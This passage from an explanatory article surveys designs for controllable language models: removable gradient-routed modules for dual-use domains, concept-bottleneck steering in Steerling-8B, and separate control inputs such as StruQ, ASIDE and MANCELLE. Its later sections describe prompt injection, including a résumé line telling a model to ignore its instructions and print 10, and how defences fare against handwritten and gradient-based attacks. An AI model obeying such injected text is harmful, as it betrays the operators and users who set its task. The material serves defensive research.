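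Shilov and colleagues also changed where the mask is applied. The earlier mask acted on a neuron's response, which blocked changes to the neuron's key but not to its value. This is because the value comes after the response. The earlier mask also cut off gradients on their way to earlier layers. SGTM computes all the gradients as usual, then discards those for the general-purpose weights just before the optimizer updates the weights.

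### Small modules beside a shared core

SGTM divides a network into one part to keep and one to remove, but a developer with several kinds of customer needs more divisions. Roland and colleagues developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to provide more. Like DEMix, GRAM has a separate module for each specialized domain, but it places the modules beside a much larger core MLP that is always active. In their 800-million-parameter model, each layer has 6,400 core neurons and four modules of 640 neurons each. The modules are for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code.

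With N datasets, one general and N − 1 specialized, the output of a GRAM layer is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each switch m is 0 or 1. The model adds the layer's output to the hidden state, as with an ordinary MLP. If the core produces (1, 0) for some token and the virology module produces (0.5, 2), the layer adds (1.5, 2) with the module on and (1, 0) with it off. A module therefore resembles a steering vector, except that a small trained network computes the vector separately for each token.

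Suppose the next training batch consists of virology papers. The core and the virology module are active in every layer, and the other three modules are off. The core already handles English and general science, so the remaining errors mostly concern virology. The optimizer always updates the virology module to reduce them. It updates the core, which here includes attention and embeddings, on only some virology batches, with a probability of one half in the dual-use experiments. On the other batches, the core still contributes to the prediction but doesn't change.

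Every batch of general web text activates and updates the core. In one out of five of these batches, the software also activates and updates a randomly chosen module, so the core is trained both with and without a module active.

After training, the developer serves the public version with the virology switch set to 0 in every layer. If a user asks how herpesviruses lie dormant, the model can use only what the core and any other active modules have learned. The biosecurity lab's version uses the same weights with the switch set to 1. If the developer releases the weights, it can delete the module first. The switch can also be set between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, the module's capability returned and general performance stayed the same.

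### Sixteen versions from one training run

Each module can be on or off regardless of the others, so every module doubles the number of possible versions. A network with a core that is always on and N − 1 modules therefore has 2^(N−1) versions, which Roland and colleagues call capability profiles. Four modules give 16 profiles, and twenty, the most they trained, would give more than a million.

Four modules give sixteen possible profiles, but some may not work as intended. The main experiments cover five of them: the core alone and the core with each single module. With fully labeled data, GRAM never trains with two modules on at once, so any combination of modules is new to the network. Hewitt's experiment with two steering vectors showed that controls that work separately can fail when combined. However, when Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules, the model did as well on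 virology as with the virology module alone. This result makes it more plausible that the ten untested profiles in between would work, though modules for closely related subjects could still interfere with each other.

### How much the core may learn

GRAM has three settings, and Roland and colleagues chose different values for their children's stories and their dual-use domains.

| Setting | What it controls | Stories | Dual-use domains |
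|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread | The chance that a specialized batch also updates the core | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | The chance that a general batch runs with a random module on | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary factor | How often each specialized domain comes up, relative to its share of the data | 1 | 4 for Lisp, 3 for the others |

The comparison uses a compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training at which that model had reached the same loss. On the stories, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved quality on the topics the model was meant to keep, increasing their ratio from 0.88 to 1.04. It also weakened isolation, increasing the ratio for switched-off topics, where lower is better, from 0.69 to 0.89.

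Core robustness works best at moderate values. When it was set to 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never processed general text in training. When it was set to 1, the core had never run without modules in training, and its score with every module off fell to 0.79.

The high auxiliary factors partly made up for a problem in the training procedure. When the software split each large batch into pieces and added up their gradients, gradients from general text diluted those meant for the modules. Roland and colleagues later found a way to keep the two kinds of gradients separate, and they now believe a factor of 1 would be enough.

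Anthropic describes the general-purpose weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text, but this is strictly true only when the auxiliary spread is 0. With a spread of 0.5 and a factor of 3, the general-purpose weights update on 1.5 times as many virology batches as a single pass through the data would contain. The isolation therefore can't come only from keeping virology text away from those weights. A likely explanation is that the module, which updates on every virology batch, learns most of the specialized material and leaves the general-purpose weights little error to correct.

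*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a concurrent design that relies on this effect without blocking any gradients. The design treats each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles as a separate source, which is far too many to give each its own module. Instead, every layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article's title selects a fixed, random-looking set of 100 sinks, so two articles share 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average.

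When a fact appears in only one article, updates from other articles disturb that article's sinks far less than they disturb the always-active neurons. The sinks learn the fact first, which removes the training pressure on the always-active neurons to learn it. A developer removes an article by turning off its sinks. This mostly removed the facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles repeated, which suits a copyright or privacy request.

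Virology is harder to remove because thousands of papers repeat its main findings, so the always-active neurons would learn them. The developer would have to treat the whole subject as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the seven Harry Potter books.

### Filtered models and adapters

GRAM tries to match data filtering, in which the developer trains a separate model for each profile and leaves out the unwanted domains. A filtered model was never trained on the removed text, so its weights hold no trace of it, although the model may infer some of the content from general sources. The drawback is that filtering takes five training runs for the profiles in the main experiments and sixteen for the full set.

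Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can provide several profiles with less compute. The developer trains one model on general data only, freezes it, and then trains an adapter for each specialized domain on that domain's text mixed with some general text. The lab gets the model with the virology adapter, and everyone else gets it without. Removing the adapter restores the filtered model exactly. This is a stronger guarantee than GRAM provides, because GRAM's core has had some training on virology.

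These adapters belong partly to each side of the debate. They are added after pretraining, but they work as switches only because the developer kept virology out of the pretraining data. In the main dual-use test, they did about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when all four domains were on at once, where the adapters interfered with one another, and when half of the training text had no labels. Roland and colleagues say they don't have a clear account of why modules combine better than adapters.

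The researchers also tested whether the form of the removable part matters, using models with 100 million parameters. Both GRAM and the method that adds specialized parts after pretraining performed about the same with LoRA adapters as with small MLPs. The choice between the two methods made a larger difference. GRAM mixes specialized text in throughout pretraining, while the other method trains on it only afterward.

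A developer with a few well-labeled domains could therefore get much of the benefit from filtering and adapters, without the considerable engineering that Roland and colleagues expect GRAM to need in production. They note that their tests favored adapters, because adapters may lack the capacity to learn from larger amounts of specialized data. Some dangerous knowledge may also overlap so much with useful knowledge that none of the three methods can separate them by dividing the data or the network.

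### Why ordinary experts aren't modules

Many large models, such as the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested, are already mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few experts. A trained matrix called the router scores each layer's experts, and only the highest-scoring ones run. Such a model can use as little as 2–15% of its parameters on a token, so it needs little compute for its size. If one of its experts specialized in virology, a developer could remove that expert without any special training of the model.

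In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that experts seldom specialize this way. For each expert in a late layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped the features by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one group. The experts averaged 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for features assigned at random. The experts are therefore somewhat coherent, but each covers many unrelated topics.

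Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why a network might not develop one expert per subject. First, unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without much interference. Second, training usually includes a penalty for using some experts much more than others. When a batch contains only a few documents, the router can even out the load only by spreading each document's tokens over many experts.

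Other studies find less useful kinds of specialization. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in late layers mostly handle narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, regardless of the text's subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that experts serving several domains contain neurons specific to one domain. Removing a whole expert would therefore also remove neurons needed for other domains.

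Routing by label avoids this problem, but Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) argue in *EMO* that labels for a whole pretraining set are hard to obtain and often ambiguous, and that fixed domains make a model less flexible. They use document boundaries instead, assuming that a document usually has one subject. Their method averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document and keeps the experts with the highest averages as a pool, from which every token in the document must choose. In a layer with 128 experts, for example, a document might get a pool of 32, from which each token uses 8. They also balance the load over many documents at once, so that the load-balancing penalty no longer scatters a single document's tokens across the experts.

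Groups of experts for subjects such as health and US politics emerged without any labels. When Wang and colleagues kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts for each subject, exam scores fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 or more in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. This shows that the model can still perform well on a subject with only a few experts. For access control, removing a subject's experts must also remove the model's ability in that subject, and Wang and colleagues propose access control only as a future use. A developer also can't know before training whether virology will get its own group of experts or share one with the rest of medicine.

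## The case for predicting through named concepts

Removable modules suit a few large subjects that a developer may want to switch off entirely. A company that wants its assistant to avoid tenancy law, or to sound less formal, needs many finer controls. Advocates of named concepts provide these controls by building thousands of such concepts into the layer the model uses to make its predictions.

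The case for predicting through named concepts rests on the difference between detecting a concept and using it. A steering vector is an estimate, made after training, of how a network represents a concept. The estimate can be good for detection but poor for control, as difference-of-means vectors were on AxBench, because a hidden state can contain information that has little effect on the output. A model can instead compute a score for each concept and multiply it by a stored direction as part of every prediction. The direction is then one of the model's parameters, so nobody has to estimate it.

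### Correcting an X-ray reading

The modern version of the idea comes from image recognition. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into scores for named concepts and f makes the prediction from those scores alone. They built these models by resizing a layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss term that penalizes wrong scores.

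One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can correct the bone spur score, and the model recalculates the grade. Without corrections, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary one. In simulated corrections, fixing two concepts reduced its typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

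Koh and colleagues also tried to find the same concepts after training, by fitting linear probes to an ordinary network. The probes' typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck. Even with an accurate probe, they would not have known how to change one concept without affecting others.

However, the bottleneck did not guarantee control. When the concept loss had too little weight in training, replacing the model's concept scores with the correct ones slightly increased its error, because the scores no longer matched their names well. Corrections helped most when f was trained on the true concept values rather than on g's predictions, although this made the model slightly less accurate without corrections.

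### When the list is too short

Ten concepts may be enough to assess a knee X-ray, but no list covers everything that determines the next word in a text. A model that predicted only from topics might capture that a sentence is about deposits but not that it needs a plural verb. Koh and colleagues suggested adding a side channel that bypasses the concepts in such cases, but warned that it would prevent clean changes to a single concept.

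Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, because named concepts such as hair color and a smile don't fully determine a picture of a face. They added an "unknown" part beside the named concepts and penalized similarity between the two so that the unknown part would encode something different. They then tried switching on an attribute that a generated face lacked. With 40 attributes, this worked in only 23% of cases, though that was far more often than the 1–3% for two similar models that received the attributes as extra inputs.

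Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) then applied the approach to protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design*, they trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and 718 concepts. They argue that a model can learn to ignore a label supplied with its input, whereas a concept inside the model is part of the calculation. Interventions on their models changed the target properties about three times as much as interventions on comparable models with input labels. Because the output layer was linear, they could also read off how strongly each concept affected each amino acid. Without generating anything, they could see which concepts had very small weights and would make poor controls.

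Gao and colleagues describe CB-LLM, a model for ordinary text that also pairs named concepts with an unnamed pathway. It uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from that pathway.

Backpack models divide predictions by word instead of by concept. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each word 16 "sense vectors" that stay the same in every context. A transformer reads the text but only decides how heavily to weight each vector. The representation used to predict the next word is

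o = Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ C(xⱼ)ₗ

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector l of word xⱼ and αⱼₗ is its weight, which is never negative. The output layer is linear here too, so an edit to a sense vector pushes predictions in the same direction wherever the word occurs, and only the strength varies. For example, the researchers found a sense vector that carried the gender associations of words such as "CEO" and "nurse". Scaling it down greatly reduced the gap between the model's predictions of "he" and "she" in a limited test.

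The Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match an ordinary model with 124 million. Nobody chose what its vectors would encode, so a developer has to inspect them after training, much like the features of an SAE. Each vector also belongs to a single word, while a subject such as tenancy law involves hundreds of words.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters that applies the concept bottleneck to general text. Guide Labs released the base model in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and training.

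Such a model needs training text with concept labels. Labels are expensive even for image collections, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out, and no team could label more than a trillion tokens by hand. Madsen and colleagues therefore built an automatic labeling system called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens, and a language model tagged each chunk with its subject, purpose and tone, producing 14 million different tags. The team grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to any chunk and ran it over 1.5 trillion tokens.

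The library has 33,732 entries. Nearly all describe content, but about 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment. About 38% fall under science, which reflects what the documents cover rather than a decision about which controls people would want.

Language models can give plausible names to meaningless clusters, so Madsen and colleagues used human annotators and raters to check the names. Nine annotators looked at the most characteristic words of each of 100 concepts and tried to name the concept. They saw a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and mostly noise in 17%. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, raters scored how well names fit the words, giving Atlas's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

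Assigning concepts to text was harder than naming them. On chunks held back from training, a judge model rated the assigned concepts' relevance at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present. Steerling learns what "tenancy law" means from these labels, so labeling errors can make control through that concept less accurate.

A developer could avoid the labeling by taking concepts from an SAE. Gao and colleagues describe CoCoMix, which trains a language model to predict SAE features as well as the next token and mixes the predicted concepts into its hidden states. Madsen and colleagues rejected SAE features for their library because the features may not match anything a person would recognize.

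### Three parts of a prediction

Steerling is a diffusion language model, trained to restore tokens that have been hidden in a text. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the position where it is most confident. Madsen and colleagues preferred this to writing from left to right because a concept usually takes several words to express, and the model can express it anywhere in the block.

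The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It takes the final hidden state h and passes it to two small networks. The known head gives each library concept a score kᵢ between 0 and 1. The unknown head gives scores uⱼ to about three times as many concepts that have no labels. Each concept also has an embedding, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, which is a learned list of numbers as long as h. The module computes

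k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ

û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

ε = h − k̂ − û

and passes the sum k̂ + û + ε to the output layer. The residual ε is whatever the two heads failed to account for. Since the output layer is linear, the logit of any token y splits into three contributions:

logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of output weights for that token.

In a simple example, each hidden state has two numbers, the output weights for "landlord" are (2, 1), and h is (1, 0.6). The known head assigns a score of 0.8 to tenancy law, whose embedding is (1, 0.5), and 0.1 to cooking, whose embedding is (−1, 1).

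| Part | What it adds to the hidden state | What it adds to the logit of "landlord" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
| Cooking | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 |
| Unknown concepts | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Residual | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| Total | (1, 0.6) | 2.6 |

Setting the tenancy-law score to 0 and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the logit by exactly 2.0, to 0.6. Steerling's software has a function for this kind of change, which *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes as replacing the predicted scores with values the operator chooses.

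The sum is exact because ε is defined as the remainder, so the parts would add up to h even if both heads produced nothing useful and the residual contained all the useful information. Exactness therefore doesn't guarantee that the model relies on its named concepts, and only training can make it do so.

The unknown concepts have no names when training ends. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that some of them pick out British spelling, typing errors, broken Unicode characters and the word "you" in six languages. An operator can steer with these concepts too, but someone first has to work out what they mean, much as people who work with SAEs have to do with SAE features.

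### Training the model to use its concepts

The pretraining objective combines four losses:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

Each λ sets the weight of one added loss. L_LM is the usual penalty for failing to predict the hidden tokens, calculated after the concept module so that every prediction passes through it.

**The concept loss** trains the known head. Atlas labels a whole chunk without marking which words express the concept, so the software combines the scores of the chunk's hidden tokens:

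k_chunk = 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

If three tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928, so one high-scoring token is enough to make the result high. The loss is −log(0.928), or about 0.07, if the chunk has the label and −log(0.072), or about 2.6, if it does not. The software averages the loss over all the known concepts.

**The reconstruction loss** trains the unknown head to cover the rest of the hidden state. Let k̂* be the known part calculated from the correct labels. The target for û is then h − k̂*, and the loss is the average squared distance from it:

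L_rec = mean ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖²

If û reaches its target and the known scores match the labels, the residual is zero.

**The independence loss** discourages the unknown head from duplicating the named concepts. If an unknown concept also tracked tenancy law, turning down the named one would leave a working copy. The software collects k̂ and û for the N hidden tokens in a batch and subtracts each one's average, which gives two matrices, Φ and Ψ. The loss is

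L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(N − 1))

where d is the length of the hidden state. It grows when any number in û tends to rise or fall with any number in k̂. It measures only linear relationships, so a more complicated copy could escape it. The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown head.

The heads' scores are unreliable early in training, so the software replaced the known scores with the correct labels every time at the start, and half the time by the end of pretraining. This technique, called teacher forcing, resembles the training method that made corrections most effective for Koh and colleagues. It also limits concept leakage, in which a score comes to carry information that its name doesn't describe.

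Guide Labs then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, a stage known as mid-training, and reduced teacher forcing to zero because no labels are available when people use the model. The team also limited each prediction to the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring unknown ones. In earlier training, the team had randomly dropped the residual at a rate of 10% so that the model would not depend on it, and they raised the rate to 30% in mid-training.

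### Adding and subtracting a concept

To steer toward a concept c, the operator takes its embedding K_c and rescales it to length 1, which gives a direction e_c. The software then adds this direction to the hidden states of all the positions still to be filled, in every layer from a chosen one onward:

h ← h + γe_c

This is activation steering with one of the model's own parameters, rescaled, in place of an average of examples.

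A given strength affects some concepts more than others, because some directions align more closely with the output weights. Steerling therefore sets the strength from the largest logit shift that the direction can cause:

γ = τ / max_y(e_c·W_y)

The target τ is the same for all concepts. If the most affected token for tenancy law is "landlord", with a shift of 0.5 per unit of strength, a target of 10 gives a strength of γ = 20. A concept whose largest shift is 2 gets γ = 5. This saves the operator from searching for a strength for each concept. But the formula covers only the direct effect of one addition on the output, while the model makes the addition in several layers, and later layers process it further.

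To combine several concepts, the operator adds their embeddings before rescaling, which Guide Labs calls "concept algebra". In the output layer, the effects of two directions on the logits add up. This is not guaranteed in earlier layers, so the interference that Hewitt found between pairs of steering vectors could occur there.

Suppression has two parts. The software pushes the hidden states away from the concept by using a negative γ, and it also lowers the logits of tokens associated with the concept. The obvious way to do the second part would be to subtract a multiple of each token's alignment with the concept, a_v = e_c·W_v. But some alignments are negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the logit. When Madsen and colleagues tried this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, it promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore subtract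 only the positive contributions:

logit(v) ← logit(v) − s × max(a_v, 0)

With s = 2, a token with alignment 1.5 loses 3 points, and a token with alignment −1 keeps the same score instead of gaining 2 points.

This correction applies in every context, so if the tenancy-law concept favors "deposit", suppressing the concept also makes the word less likely in an answer about river sediment. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes removing a concept this way as unlearning, but the weights don't change, so anyone who controls the settings can reverse the removal.

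### Practicing the intervention

The pretrained Steerling was hard to steer, which shows that a direction the model uses is not automatically a good control. Adding a concept's embedding brought the concept into the text more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing got much worse. For roughly a third of the concepts, the known head's score stayed near zero at every strength the team tried. Madsen and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the training, in which the model had never processed a hidden state with an added concept.

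The architecture suggests a more specific reason. The concept module uses K_c to build its output after the known head has scored the concept. Steering adds K_c earlier, to the hidden states from which the known head computes its scores. Pretraining did not directly require the head to recognize K_c in those states.

Mid-training therefore included practice. For this, Guide Labs needed labels for individual tokens, and prepared a set of about 400 million. In four short phases near the start of mid-training, the software added γK_c to the hidden states at hidden positions labeled with concept c, as it would during steering, and applied two new losses. The first rewards the model for activating the concept:

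L_respond = −mean log k_c

A score of 0.25 at a position where the software injected the concept costs about 1.4, and a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1.

A high score doesn't ensure relevant text, because the concept's direction may still favor filler words. The second loss rewards the model for expressing the concept:

L_express = −mean log P(T_c)

P(T_c) is the total probability that the model gives to a set of tokens characteristic of the concept. The team chose these tokens by lift, which is a token's frequency in chunks with the concept divided by its frequency in all the text. If "landlord" makes up 0.2% of the tokens in chunks about tenancy law and 0.01% overall, its lift is 20. Raising P(T_c) from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the loss from about 3.0 to 0.7. During these phases, the team left the ordinary language loss on to keep the text coherent and turned off the concept, reconstruction and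 independence losses.

Madsen and colleagues compared two shorter mid-training runs that differed only in whether they included this practice. The run that included it produced steered text that was better written and contained more of the target concept, and general benchmark scores hardly changed. However, the express loss rewards characteristic words, so it suits a topic such as "tenancy law" better than a tone such as sarcasm. A model could also satisfy it by mentioning landlords without writing anything sensible about them.

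The improvement supports training a model for the intervention it will later undergo. This argument differs somewhat from the one about directions the model already uses. ReFT-r1, the trained steering method in AxBench, fits a vector to a finished model, while Steerling's practice phases also train the model to respond to the vector. A developer could presumably train an ordinary transformer to respond to a fixed set of vectors in the same way, without a concept module.

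The module would still contribute a score for each concept, which the respond loss needs, and a stable set of names. Madsen and colleagues point out that a direction found in one model may not work in another model from an equally good training run. Steerling's library is fixed before training, so if Guide Labs trains a successor with the same library, "tenancy law" will again have a score and an embedding, and the company won't have to search for either.

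## The case for a separate control input

When an operator steers Steerling, the control enters the same hidden states that carry the user's text. Advocates of a separate control input object to this mixing. In ordinary models it starts at the input, where the company's instruction to avoid tenancy law, the customer's question and any document the customer pastes in all arrive as one sequence of tokens. The architecture does not mark which tokens are instructions and which are material to work on, so anyone who writes part of the text can shift what the model treats as its task.

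*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of flaw back to early payphones, which signaled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line as the caller's voice. Callers could phone for free by playing that tone on a toy whistle from a cereal box. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Database programmers fixed a similar weakness by passing commands and user data as separate arguments instead of joining them into one string.

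Language models still receive instructions and data through the same input, which makes prompt injection possible. Suppose an employer asks a model to rate résumés from 1 to 10. An applicant can add a line in tiny print that tells the model to ignore its instructions and print 10. The same weakness can cause problems without an attacker, when the text of a long conversation pulls an assistant away from the behavior it learned in post-training.

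### Estimating the source

Castillo and colleagues explain the problem with a simplified picture of pretraining. Suppose all the training text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit, without labels. To predict the next token x, the model has to infer the source f from the text so far, and its prediction is a weighted average:

p(x | text) = Σ_f p(x | text, f) × p(f | text)

The second factor is the model's estimate of the source. It depends only on the text, so it "belongs to whoever writes the context".

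Suppose the text ends with "The tenant moved out of the", and the next word is either "dwelling" or "place". In such sentences, the word is "dwelling" 90% of the time on Wikipedia and "place" 90% of the time on Reddit. The model initially gives Wikipedia a 90% probability of being the source, so it gives "place" a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A user then inserts chatty sentences earlier in the text, each four times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. By Bayes' rule, each inserted sentence multiplies the odds that the source is Reddit by four.

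| Chatty sentences | Estimated chance of Wikipedia | "place", no source given | "place", source set to Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 18% | 10% |
| 1 | 69% | 35% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 61% | 10% |
| 3 | 12% | 80% | 10% |

A conditioned model receives the source as an input. If the operator sets it to Wikipedia, the formula no longer includes an estimate of the source, so the user's sentences no longer affect the choice of source.

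The example assumes that the chatty sentences affect only the estimate of the source. In a real model, p(x | text, f) also depends on the text, so those sentences can still affect the prediction directly when the source is supplied. Accurately labeled training data also contains few Wikipedia articles that read like Reddit, so training rarely covers the conflict between label and text that an operator most needs the model to handle.

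### Labels written into the text

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on text that began with a control code. Most codes named the source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum, so nobody had to label the text by hand. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a scene with screaming under the code for horror, and a four-star product review under the code for reviews. A researcher can also compare the probability of a passage under each code to see which part of the training data it most resembles.

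*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) labelled text by quality instead of source. In one experiment, the researchers used a classifier to score each sentence of the pretraining data for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned from offensive text, which filtering would have removed, but the researchers started each generation with the "good" marker. The generated text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. Adding the markers only in fine-tuning was much less effective, even with 1.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning, about half as many as in the full pretraining run. These models had only 124 million parameters, but the result is direct evidence for introducing a control early.

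Web addresses can serve as labels too. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's domain name before its text. Operators could then steer the model with a real or invented address. On a test of common-sense questions, the address of a trivia site raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. A model trained with addresses throughout pretraining did worse when the address was missing, so the researchers left them out for the last 10%.

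*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa et al., 2025) studied the effect of missing labels in artificial languages, where the grammar that produced each text was known. Training with labels reduced the prediction loss only if the model also received a label when in use. Given a five-token prompt and no label, a model trained on full labels never continued the text grammatically, while a model trained without labels did so 81% of the time. With 25 tokens, the two were about equal. A model that often receives the source in training has less need to learn to infer it, which is a handicap for a chatbot whose users open with short messages.

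Labels can be good controls even if they don't speed up learning. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that, among several kinds of label, only web addresses sped up pretraining, but models trained with labels were easier to steer than standard ones.

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained one model to rate chat assistants' replies from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including humor, toxicity and helpfulness, and used it to rate a large set of conversations. They then fine-tuned a second model to produce each reply from the question and the ratings, so a user could ask for humor at 9 and toxicity at 0. Finally, the second model generated replies with quality set to 9, the first model rated them, and the second trained on the rated replies. As *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out, this procedure does not explicitly force the replies to match the requested levels. A later version,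 SteerLM 2.0, adds a training term for that purpose.

SteerLM adds labels after pretraining, while the other methods in this group add them during pretraining. All of them put the label in the same sequence as the text, so a user's words can still counteract an operator's label.

### Marking text as data

StruQ puts the application's instruction and the data it works on in separate slots. A program in front of the model surrounds each part with reserved marker tokens and deletes any copies of the markers from the data, so that an attacker cannot forge them. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can create another. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on normal examples mixed with examples that had a stray instruction in the data and a target reply that did not follow it.

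The network stays the same, so the separation depends on the format and on how well the training generalizes. In tests on two small models, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. An automated attack that used the model's gradients still succeeded in more than half of cases, down from almost all.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) also changes the network. An ordinary model uses the same embedding for a token wherever it occurs, and has to infer from context whether the token is part of an instruction or data. ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees before the first layer. It takes the numbers in the embedding in pairs and turns each (a, b) into (−b, a). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which is at right angles to (3, 1) because their dot product, 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3, is 0.

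Rotating the embeddings of an email's words gives "ignore" in the email a different embedding from "ignore" in an instruction. The rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the email's words keep their relationships to one another, and the model can reuse what it learned about them in pretraining. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters.

Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to several pretrained models and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they inserted an unrelated request into either the instruction or the data. A model scored well if it carried out the request only when it appeared in the instruction. ASIDE scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than the same models fine-tuned with markers and an explanatory prompt, and it also made prompt injections less successful. ISE, an earlier method that adds a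 learned vector to data embeddings instead of rotating them, brought no consistent improvement. The fine-tuning data was the same, so the gain must come from the rotation.

ASIDE counts as a built-in control because the architecture itself distinguishes instructions from data, even though a developer can add it after pretraining. It requires software that can label every token as one or the other. This suits an email program, where the contents of a message are always data, better than a chatbot whose users mix questions with pasted text. The rotation only marks the data, so later layers can still combine it freely with the instruction, and the model has to learn what the mark means from fine-tuning.

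### A channel the text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues separate the two streams more thoroughly, and do so from the start of pretraining. They named their model, MANCELLE-3B, after one of the first cars with a steering wheel. It has about 3 billion parameters, divided between two networks. A decoder reads and writes text like an ordinary language model, while an encoder reads only control signals. Preparing a document for training takes four steps:

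1. **Divide the text.** The software cuts the document into segments of 128 tokens.
2. **Extract features.** It runs each segment through Google's Gemma 3 model, and an SAE trained on that model detects which of 65,536 features are active. Gemma doesn't see the preceding segments, so the features describe only this one.
3. **Convert features into control units.** Each unit stands for a group of related SAE features and is active if any of them is.
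4. **Choose a signal.** The signal marks some units as present in the segment and others as absent, and leaves out the rest.

The number of units in a signal varies at random, up to 48 of each kind, so that the model does not learn to depend on a fixed number. The units marked present are those most active relative to their own usual ranges.

Raw SAE features would make poor control inputs. Castillo and colleagues discarded features that were active in more than half of all segments or in almost none, and had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reject those without a consistent meaning. They grouped the remaining 16,261 features by description into about 1,700 clusters. But more than 400 clusters were active in a typical segment, and most of those were generic, so they kept the 844 clusters that together covered the training text best, with at most 100 active in any segment.

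During pretraining, the decoder predicts the segment from the earlier text and the signal. Each decoder layer has an additional attention step, called cross-attention, that takes information from the encoder's output. The encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so the text cannot change what the encoder computes from a signal.

A company's prompt already has part of this protection. In a model that processes text from left to right, later tokens cannot alter the hidden states of earlier ones, so a customer's message cannot change those of the company's instruction. But the customer can write a second text instruction, and both can then affect the output. No one can write MANCELLE's control units in a message, because they are not part of the text vocabulary.

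### Making the signal worth reading

A protected channel is useless if the decoder ignores it. Castillo and colleagues prove that training rewards the decoder for using a signal only if the signal carries information that the context lacks.

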